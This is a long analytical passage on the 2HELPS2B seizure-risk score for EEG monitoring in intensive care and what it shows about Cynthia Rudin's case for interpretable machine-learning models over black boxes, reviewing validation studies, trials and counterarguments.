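*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* reports a 22.5% reduction in monitoring time, short of the hospital's 30% goal. That figure matches the drop from 28 hours in December to 21.7 in February. Comparing the averages for all the months before and after gives a reduction of about 17%. Patients with a score of 0 still spent more than 16 hours on the EEG, so most of the possible reduction was not achieved. Some of the longest recordings were of patients after cardiac arrest, for whom doctors may have wanted the EEG to judge prognosis.

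None of the 101 patients with scores of up to 2 had a seizure, and their charts recorded no clinical seizures after monitoring ended, though the score's published risks imply about 16 seizures in this group (16 patients had zero points, 47 had one and 38 had two). All 18 adults with higher scores had seizures. Such a perfect split is unlikely for a score with an AUC of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that some readers already knew about the seizures when they assigned the scores. Silent seizures after the EEG was removed would also have gone unnoticed. The Galveston team did not measure costs or the effect on patients' recovery.

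Rubinos also described a hospital in Mexico City with a single EEG machine. Its doctors used to keep each patient on it for 24 to 48 hours, as the guidelines advise. Now they move the machine to the next patient if the current one scores 0. Hospitals like this may benefit most from the score, but this hospital's results are not yet available.

### Shorter and simpler recordings

Rapid-response EEG uses fewer electrodes than standard EEG, and staff can put them on with little training. In 2024, Kalkach-Aparicio, Fatima and colleagues tested whether 2HELPS2B works with this equipment. They looked back at 240 patients who had at least an hour of rapid EEG followed by a standard recording, according to a summary by Chuang, a neurologist at Weill Cornell Medical College.

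The AUC was 0.85, according to Physician's Weekly, a medical news site. Among patients who scored 0, 2.1% had a later seizure, compared with 1.6% in a matched group with standard EEG. The confidence interval for the 2.1% reaches 6.2%, so the true risk could be above the 5% limit. Chuang notes that rapid EEG can miss seizures near the top of the head, and that the disposable equipment is expensive. Three of the four hospitals (Yale, Massachusetts General and Wisconsin) had ties to the original team, though Wisconsin supplied only comparison patients.

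Many hospitals have only routine EEG, which lasts 20 to 30 minutes. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied the score to 670 of these recordings at a hospital in Taiwan. After they excluded recordings that already showed a seizure, the score had an AUC of 0.881 for predicting seizures in the next 24 hours, and no patient who scored 0 had one. A cut-off of two points identified 69.8% of the 86 patients who had seizures and missed the other 26, who had scored 1.

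This is the most independent of these tests, but it measured a different outcome. The hospital had no cEEG, so Hsiao and colleagues mostly counted seizures that staff could see, whereas the score is meant to predict silent ones. Much of the accuracy may also have come from the patients' history. Of the cases with a later seizure, 92% had a prior seizure, compared with 39% of those without, while only three of the 670 recordings contained a BIRD.

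### Disagreement over stopping early

Some specialists favour much longer monitoring. Cleveland Clinic's *Continuous EEG in Critically Ill Patients* (2022) describes a study of 2,402 patients, 316 of whom had seizures without outward signs. The number of patients with a detected seizure rose steadily over the first 36 hours, so the researchers recommended 36 hours of monitoring as the standard. They advised 48 hours for patients in a coma and less than 24 for awake patients without epileptiform discharges.

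The Cleveland researchers did not test 2HELPS2B, and an average across all patients does not show that those who score 0 need 36 hours of EEG. The two approaches differ most for comatose patients. A comatose patient with no history of seizures and no relevant findings would get up to 90 minutes of EEG under the 2020 rule and two days under Cleveland's. Coma did not predict seizures in the 2020 data. It did in an earlier study by Struck's group, but comatose patients who would have scored 0 needed only 1.2 hours of EEG for their seizure risk to fall below 5%.

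No professional society appears to recommend the score in a guideline. According to Rubinos, current US guidance still recommends 24 to 48 hours of EEG monitoring. In their 2022 review, Sharma and colleagues write only that the score "may be used". Ceribell sells rapid EEG and would benefit from an endorsement, but its *Medical Society Guidelines Emphasize the Need for Prompt EEG Monitoring* quotes support for the score only from a 2024 conference-style document on prolonged silent seizures, listed under "other resources". MDCalc repeats the 2020 rule but adds that some experts want several hours without seizures before they stop monitoring.

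### Whether the score saves lives

In Kingery's article, Westover argues that the score helps hospitals monitor people whose seizures would otherwise go unnoticed, and that this is "saving lives and saving brains". The argument holds only if shorter recordings free up machines, hospitals use them for other patients, the extra monitoring finds seizures, and treating those seizures prevents deaths.

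The best evidence on the last two steps comes from CERTA, the Swiss trial of continuous and routine EEG that Rossetti, Schindler and colleagues reported in *Continuous vs Routine Electroencephalogram in Critically Ill Adults With Altered Consciousness*. Continuous EEG detected seizures in 3.4 times as many patients as routine EEG did, and doctors changed seizure drugs 1.8 times as often. Yet according to Physician's Weekly, 89 of 182 patients in the continuous group had died after six months, and 88 of 182 in the routine group. The relative risk of death was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.26).

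So finding and treating more seizures did not measurably reduce deaths, though the confidence interval ranges from a 17% reduction to a 26% increase. *Continuous Versus Routine EEG in Critically Ill Patients Without Primary Neurologic Condition*, a later analysis of the same data, explains that the trial excluded patients with a seizure in the previous 36 hours. These patients may gain more from monitoring. Everyone in the routine group also had two EEGs, while the score is supposed to help people who would otherwise have none. CERTA doesn't disprove Westover's claim, but it does mean we can't assume that more monitoring reduces deaths. It also offers some reassurance about shorter recordings, since patients with two brief EEGs survived about as often as those with 30 hours or more.

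In *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, Roosemberg, Bolaños and colleagues (2026) studied 33 patients in Ecuador who remained unresponsive after doctors stopped their sedation. Five of the nine patients with scores of 2 or more died in hospital, compared with five of the 24 with lower scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. Four of the nine showed no improvement in consciousness, compared with one of the 24. The researchers did not adjust for how ill the patients were, so even a clear link between high scores and death might only reflect more severe brain illness.

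Only a trial that randomly assigned patients or hospitals to score-guided or usual monitoring could show whether using the score changes outcomes, and no such trial appears to exist. Veeva's *Duration of EEG and Treatment Outcomes in Critical Care* describes a study in Basel that will compare EEG duration with outcomes in 800 patients. These patients were treated between 2014 and early 2025, and their doctors had already decided how long to record.

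## What Rudin says the score proves, and how far it does

### Her case against explaining black boxes

Rudin uses "black box" for any model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Developers often build a second, simpler model that imitates the black box and call it an explanation. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this is unsafe when the stakes are high. If the second model matched the black box exactly, nobody would need the black box. The second model must therefore be wrong in places, and the user cannot tell where.

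An imitation can also reach the right prediction for the wrong reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, ProPublica's model could match COMPAS's scores even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

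2HELPS2B needs no second model to explain it, because the points show the whole calculation. This also helps a doctor who knows something that the score leaves out. The doctor can see at once that a brain haemorrhage, for example, adds no points, although the table does not show how much it should change the estimate. By contrast, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

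Long lists of inputs also make data-entry errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 6% of forms with six inputs.

Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate on structured data, meaning data already organised into meaningful variables such as age or a prior seizure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1%. Reading the models and correcting the data improved the predictions much more. On data from Florida, three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. That comparison is weak evidence about complex models, however, because COMPAS is a black box only in that it is secret. Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable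 if its owner published it.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

### What she has claimed for 2HELPS2B

The 2018 paper illustrates point scores with a different RiskSLIM model, which predicts rearrest. Rudin discusses 2HELPS2B elsewhere, mostly in modest terms. In 2019 she told Kingery that clinicians can memorise the score from its name. She added that it looks like something doctors would devise themselves but is "a full-blown machine learning model".

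The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites 2HELPS2B as a score that intensive care units use to make treatment decisions. This goes beyond its validated use, deciding how long to record an EEG. Rudin and her co-authors are more careful about trust, arguing that readable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", since a user who can see the calculation may reject it.

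For example, anyone can find the change in the score's wording between 2017 and 2020 by comparing two short tables, which would be much harder with two versions of a neural network. But somebody still has to act on the change, and MDCalc has kept the older wording.

Later accounts emphasize adoption more. AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022), a report on a prize lecture by Rudin, describes the score as widely used. Rudin presented it as an example of what simple models can do with tabular data (rows and columns of meaningful variables), on which she said all methods perform about equally well. In 2025, Duke Today's *A Tool That Helps Predict a Brain-Damaging Seizure* quoted her as saying, "There was no model to do this before." It also gave Westover's estimate that at least 90% of hospitals with any EEG service in intensive care use the score.

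Both Duke articles say the score saves lives, but neither quotes Rudin on this. Kingery writes that the developers as a group forecast that nationwide use would save many lives.

A supporter of readable models could conclude from this that such a model can be accurate enough to use, that it is no less accurate than a black box, and that doctors adopted the score because they could read it. The evidence for these three conclusions varies widely in strength.

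### Accurate enough to use

The 2020 validation is good evidence that a readable model can be accurate enough, at least for deciding whether to stop recording after an hour. The forecasts for high scores are less reliable, but the recording rule depends only on whether a patient has two points or more.

Rudin says that no earlier model existed. A score can be more useful than recording every patient for the same length of time, even if a better model is possible.

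### The missing comparison with a black box

Nobody seems to have tested whether 2HELPS2B performs worse than a black-box model. The development papers compared the score only with forms of logistic regression, and no published study appears to compare it with boosted trees, random forests or a neural network on the same seizure data.

The 2021 survey by Rudin and colleagues includes an imagined example of what better software could do, which could be mistaken for such a test. In it, a physician wants to predict seizures from about 70 variables and gets a poor model by rounding the coefficients of a regression. Using new software, the physician then finds that a boosted tree (a model that adds up many small decision trees) is much more accurate, and that some point scores are about as accurate as the tree. The example does not describe how 2HELPS2B was built.

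The regression with 21 variables ranked patients slightly better than the score did, so the score probably lost some accuracy. But that regression gives each finding a fixed weight, whatever else the patient has. A boosted tree could learn that two findings are more dangerous together than the sum of their separate weights. The best possible model could therefore outperform the score by more than the regression did.

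Rudin has a theoretical reason to expect a small gap. In Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, she relies on the idea of a Rashomon set, which is the set of all models that predict a given data set about as well as the best one. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Her argument starts from noise, meaning that cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes. It goes roughly like this:

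1. Noise makes a model's measured performance vary more, so models that looked good on the original data do worse on new data.
2. Analysts respond by restricting themselves to a simpler class of models.
3. Within that class, a larger share of the models perform about equally well.
4. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely, so a large set of good models probably includes some that people can read.

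The seizure data are noisy in this sense, since some recordings with two points contain a seizure and most do not. But the argument only makes a small gap likely, and its size still has to be measured. The amount of noise also depends on the inputs. A network that received the raw EEG would have information that the six items leave out, such as how often the discharges occur and whether they are becoming more frequent. It might therefore predict some outcomes that look random from the 2HELPS2B score alone.

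### A closer test: predicting deaths in intensive care

Rudin's group has compared readable scores with black boxes on a related problem, predicting whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) built their scores with GroupFasterRisk, a successor to RiskSLIM that can handle larger scores.

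GroupFasterRisk gives up the proof that a score is the best possible. It first fits a regression with few variables and decimal weights, then collects other solutions that fit about as well, and finally rounds them. To reduce rounding error, it scales the weights up before rounding and divides the patient's total by the same factor before computing the risk. This avoids the distorted percentages that ordinary rescaling produces. With about 30,000 patients and 49 variables, a run takes at most two hours on a laptop. It produces several scores of similar accuracy, so doctors can choose the one that makes the most medical sense.

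Zhu and colleagues trained the scores on patients from one Boston hospital and tested them on a separate database from many US hospitals. The table compares them with three established mortality scores.

| Score | Variables | AUC in the other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.844 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.859 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.864 |
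| APACHE IVa | 142 | 0.873 |

The new scores did better than old ones that used a similar number of variables. APACHE IVa had a slightly higher AUC than the 40-variable score, but it needs more than three times as many variables.

None of these established scores is a black box in the sense of being too complicated to understand. Zhu and colleagues ran a separate comparison on the Boston data that included random forests and boosted trees. The random forests had the highest AUC of all the models, but used about a million parameters, while the GroupFasterRisk scores used at most 82. Zhu and colleagues describe the performance as comparable and emphasise how much simpler their scores are. That is a fair case for using the scores, although they came close to the best black box without quite matching it.

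The result also applies poorly to 2HELPS2B. AUC kept rising as the scores gained variables, until they had about 30. Even the 15-variable score has dozens of point values and fills a page, so nobody could memorise it from its name. Limiting a score to six items is much more restrictive and may reduce accuracy more.

### Why hospitals adopted it

Westover told Duke Today that the score is widely used partly because it is simple. The 90% figure is his own estimate, and the article cites no survey. Even if it is roughly right, the score has several advantages that have little to do with whether doctors can inspect how it calculates risk.

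2HELPS2B is free and needs no software or new equipment. According to Hsiao and colleagues, its items follow the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's standard terminology, so many EEG readers already record most of what it needs. Demand for monitoring was growing quickly. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* cites a more than 100% increase over five years in Medicare claims for long-term video EEG. Hospitals short of machines and staff had good reason to want any credible rule for stopping monitoring early, and they had no other model to choose, interpretable or not.

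Readability and ease of use are hard to separate here because both come from the model's six items and small whole-number weights, which are easy to check and to add up in one's head. Rudin can reasonably claim credit for both. One could test which mattered more for adoption with a free phone app that takes the same six findings and returns the same percentage without showing the weights. If hospitals took up the app as readily as the point table, convenience would explain the adoption better than readability. Nobody appears to have run that experiment, or asked doctors whether they would have refused the app.

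Evidence from other models is mixed on whether interpretability affects adoption. Zhu and colleagues say that, as far as they know, no intensive care unit has adopted OASIS+, a group of mostly black-box models that predicted deaths better than several standard scores. They blame the difficulty of troubleshooting and using such models, but they do not test that explanation. But courts across the United States use COMPAS even though they cannot see its formula. Rudin argues that companies profit from secrecy, so a model's adoption may depend as much on who sells it as on whether people can understand it.

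### The expert who comes before the score

Someone has to find the patterns in an hour of EEG before anyone can add up the points. In the study by Roosemberg and colleagues, a board-certified clinical neurophysiologist read the recordings. A sceptic could therefore say that 2HELPS2B makes only the addition interpretable, since the harder work of finding the patterns takes place in an expert's head, and other experts often disagree with the result.

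This limits what the score can show about Rudin's general argument. She claims that readable models do well on structured data, and here trained people create the structure by turning a continuous electrical signal into yes-or-no findings. Her calculation about typing errors also understates the risk, because expert readers disagree so often that a wrong input is far more likely than a 1% error rate would suggest. Still, a second reader can challenge specific written findings, such as whether a pattern is lateralized.

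Rudin and Westover's groups have since tried to make the EEG-reading step interpretable too. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes ProtoPMed-EEG, a neural network that sorts EEG samples into seizures, LPDs, LRDA, the two generalized patterns and "other". It classifies a new sample by comparing it with prototypes, real EEG samples selected during training.

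The network converts 50 seconds of EEG into a list of 1,275 numbers. It treats this list as a direction in space and measures the angle between it and each prototype's direction. A small angle means the samples are similar. Each prototype then adds to the total for its class, and the network converts the totals into probabilities. Some prototypes belong to two classes, because many patterns fall between classes such as LPDs and seizures. The user sees the new EEG next to the prototypes it most resembles.

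Barnett and colleagues trained and tested ProtoPMed-EEG on the same samples that Jing's team had used to study disagreement among experts. They kept each patient's samples in either the training or the test half, and took the majority vote of the human raters as the correct answer. The network's AUC was 0.87 for seizures, 0.93 for LPDs and 0.92 for LRDA. It had a higher AUC than SPaRCNet, a black-box network for the same task, on all five named patterns. However, ProtoPMed-EEG started from SPaRCNet's weights, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. On 1,500 samples from another Boston hospital, its average AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.85.

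The team also asked eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts, to classify 100 samples with and without the network's help. With help, their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and they took about seven seconds longer per sample. This is a large improvement, but experts largely agreed on these samples. The screen showed a bar chart of the network's predictions beside the matching prototype, so users could have improved just by choosing the class with the tallest bar. To show that the prototypes mattered, the study would have needed a group that saw only the predictions.

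Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that only the last steps of the network are interpretable. A doctor can see that the network rates two EEGs as similar, but has to guess whether it is responding to the shape of the waves, their spacing or something irrelevant. The 2021 survey distinguishes fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation people can follow, from partially interpretable ones. 2HELPS2B belongs to the first group and ProtoPMed-EEG to the second.

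The new networks also cover only part of the score. ProtoPMed-EEG could supply most of the L item. Tang, Willard and colleagues (2023) use the same approach in *ProtoEEGNet* to find epileptiform discharges, which would supply the E item. They report accuracy equal to that of the best existing models. Neither network is designed to identify BIRDs or plus features, so for now a hospital without a trained reader could not use them to compute the whole score.

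### Whether proven accuracy is enough

Some medical ethicists reject the demand for readable models altogether. They point out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and still don't fully understand how lithium steadies mood. Trials showed that the drugs worked, which was reason enough to prescribe them. Plausible explanations have sometimes done harm, as when surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed a mistaken theory of how the disease spread. These ethicists argue that a hospital should choose the model that performs best in careful tests, because choosing a less accurate one for its readability would harm some patients.

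2HELPS2B is easy to read, but its points reflect statistical associations and don't explain why lateralized periodic discharges go with seizures. Doctors have reason to rely on the score because it held up when Struck and colleagues tested it on new patients. If it had failed, its clear arithmetic would not have been a good reason to use it.

Rudin has already accepted part of this. In the 2025 paper, she writes that a model can be interpretable without describing causes, and gives predicting future crimes from past ones as an example. Judging from her published work, she would probably reply to the rest that the ethicists assume a choice between accuracy and readability that rarely arises with noisy, structured data. Her proposed ban would apply only where a readable model performs equally well, so it would not force a hospital to accept worse predictions.

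She would probably add that a good test result can mislead. Her 2018 paper describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of machine and had no direct bearing on the disease. A model like that can score well in one hospital and fail in another with different equipment. (The researchers did discover the problem, though, even with a black box. Testing at other sites and looking inside the model can both catch such errors.)

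*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a strong case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

Rudin's current view partly allows for that distinction. In an August 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she says she dislikes deploying anything she doesn't understand if she can avoid it. She and her collaborators have now proved mathematically that simple models can match complex ones under fairly general kinds of noise. But she accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, and where a person can check or correct the output afterwards, as when software outlines organs on a scan. She also says nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for large language models.

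By that standard, an opaque network that marks possible LPDs and BIRDs might be acceptable if a trained reader confirms each one before adding up the points. The network would be harder to justify at night in a hospital with no such reader on duty, which is where automatic reading would help most.
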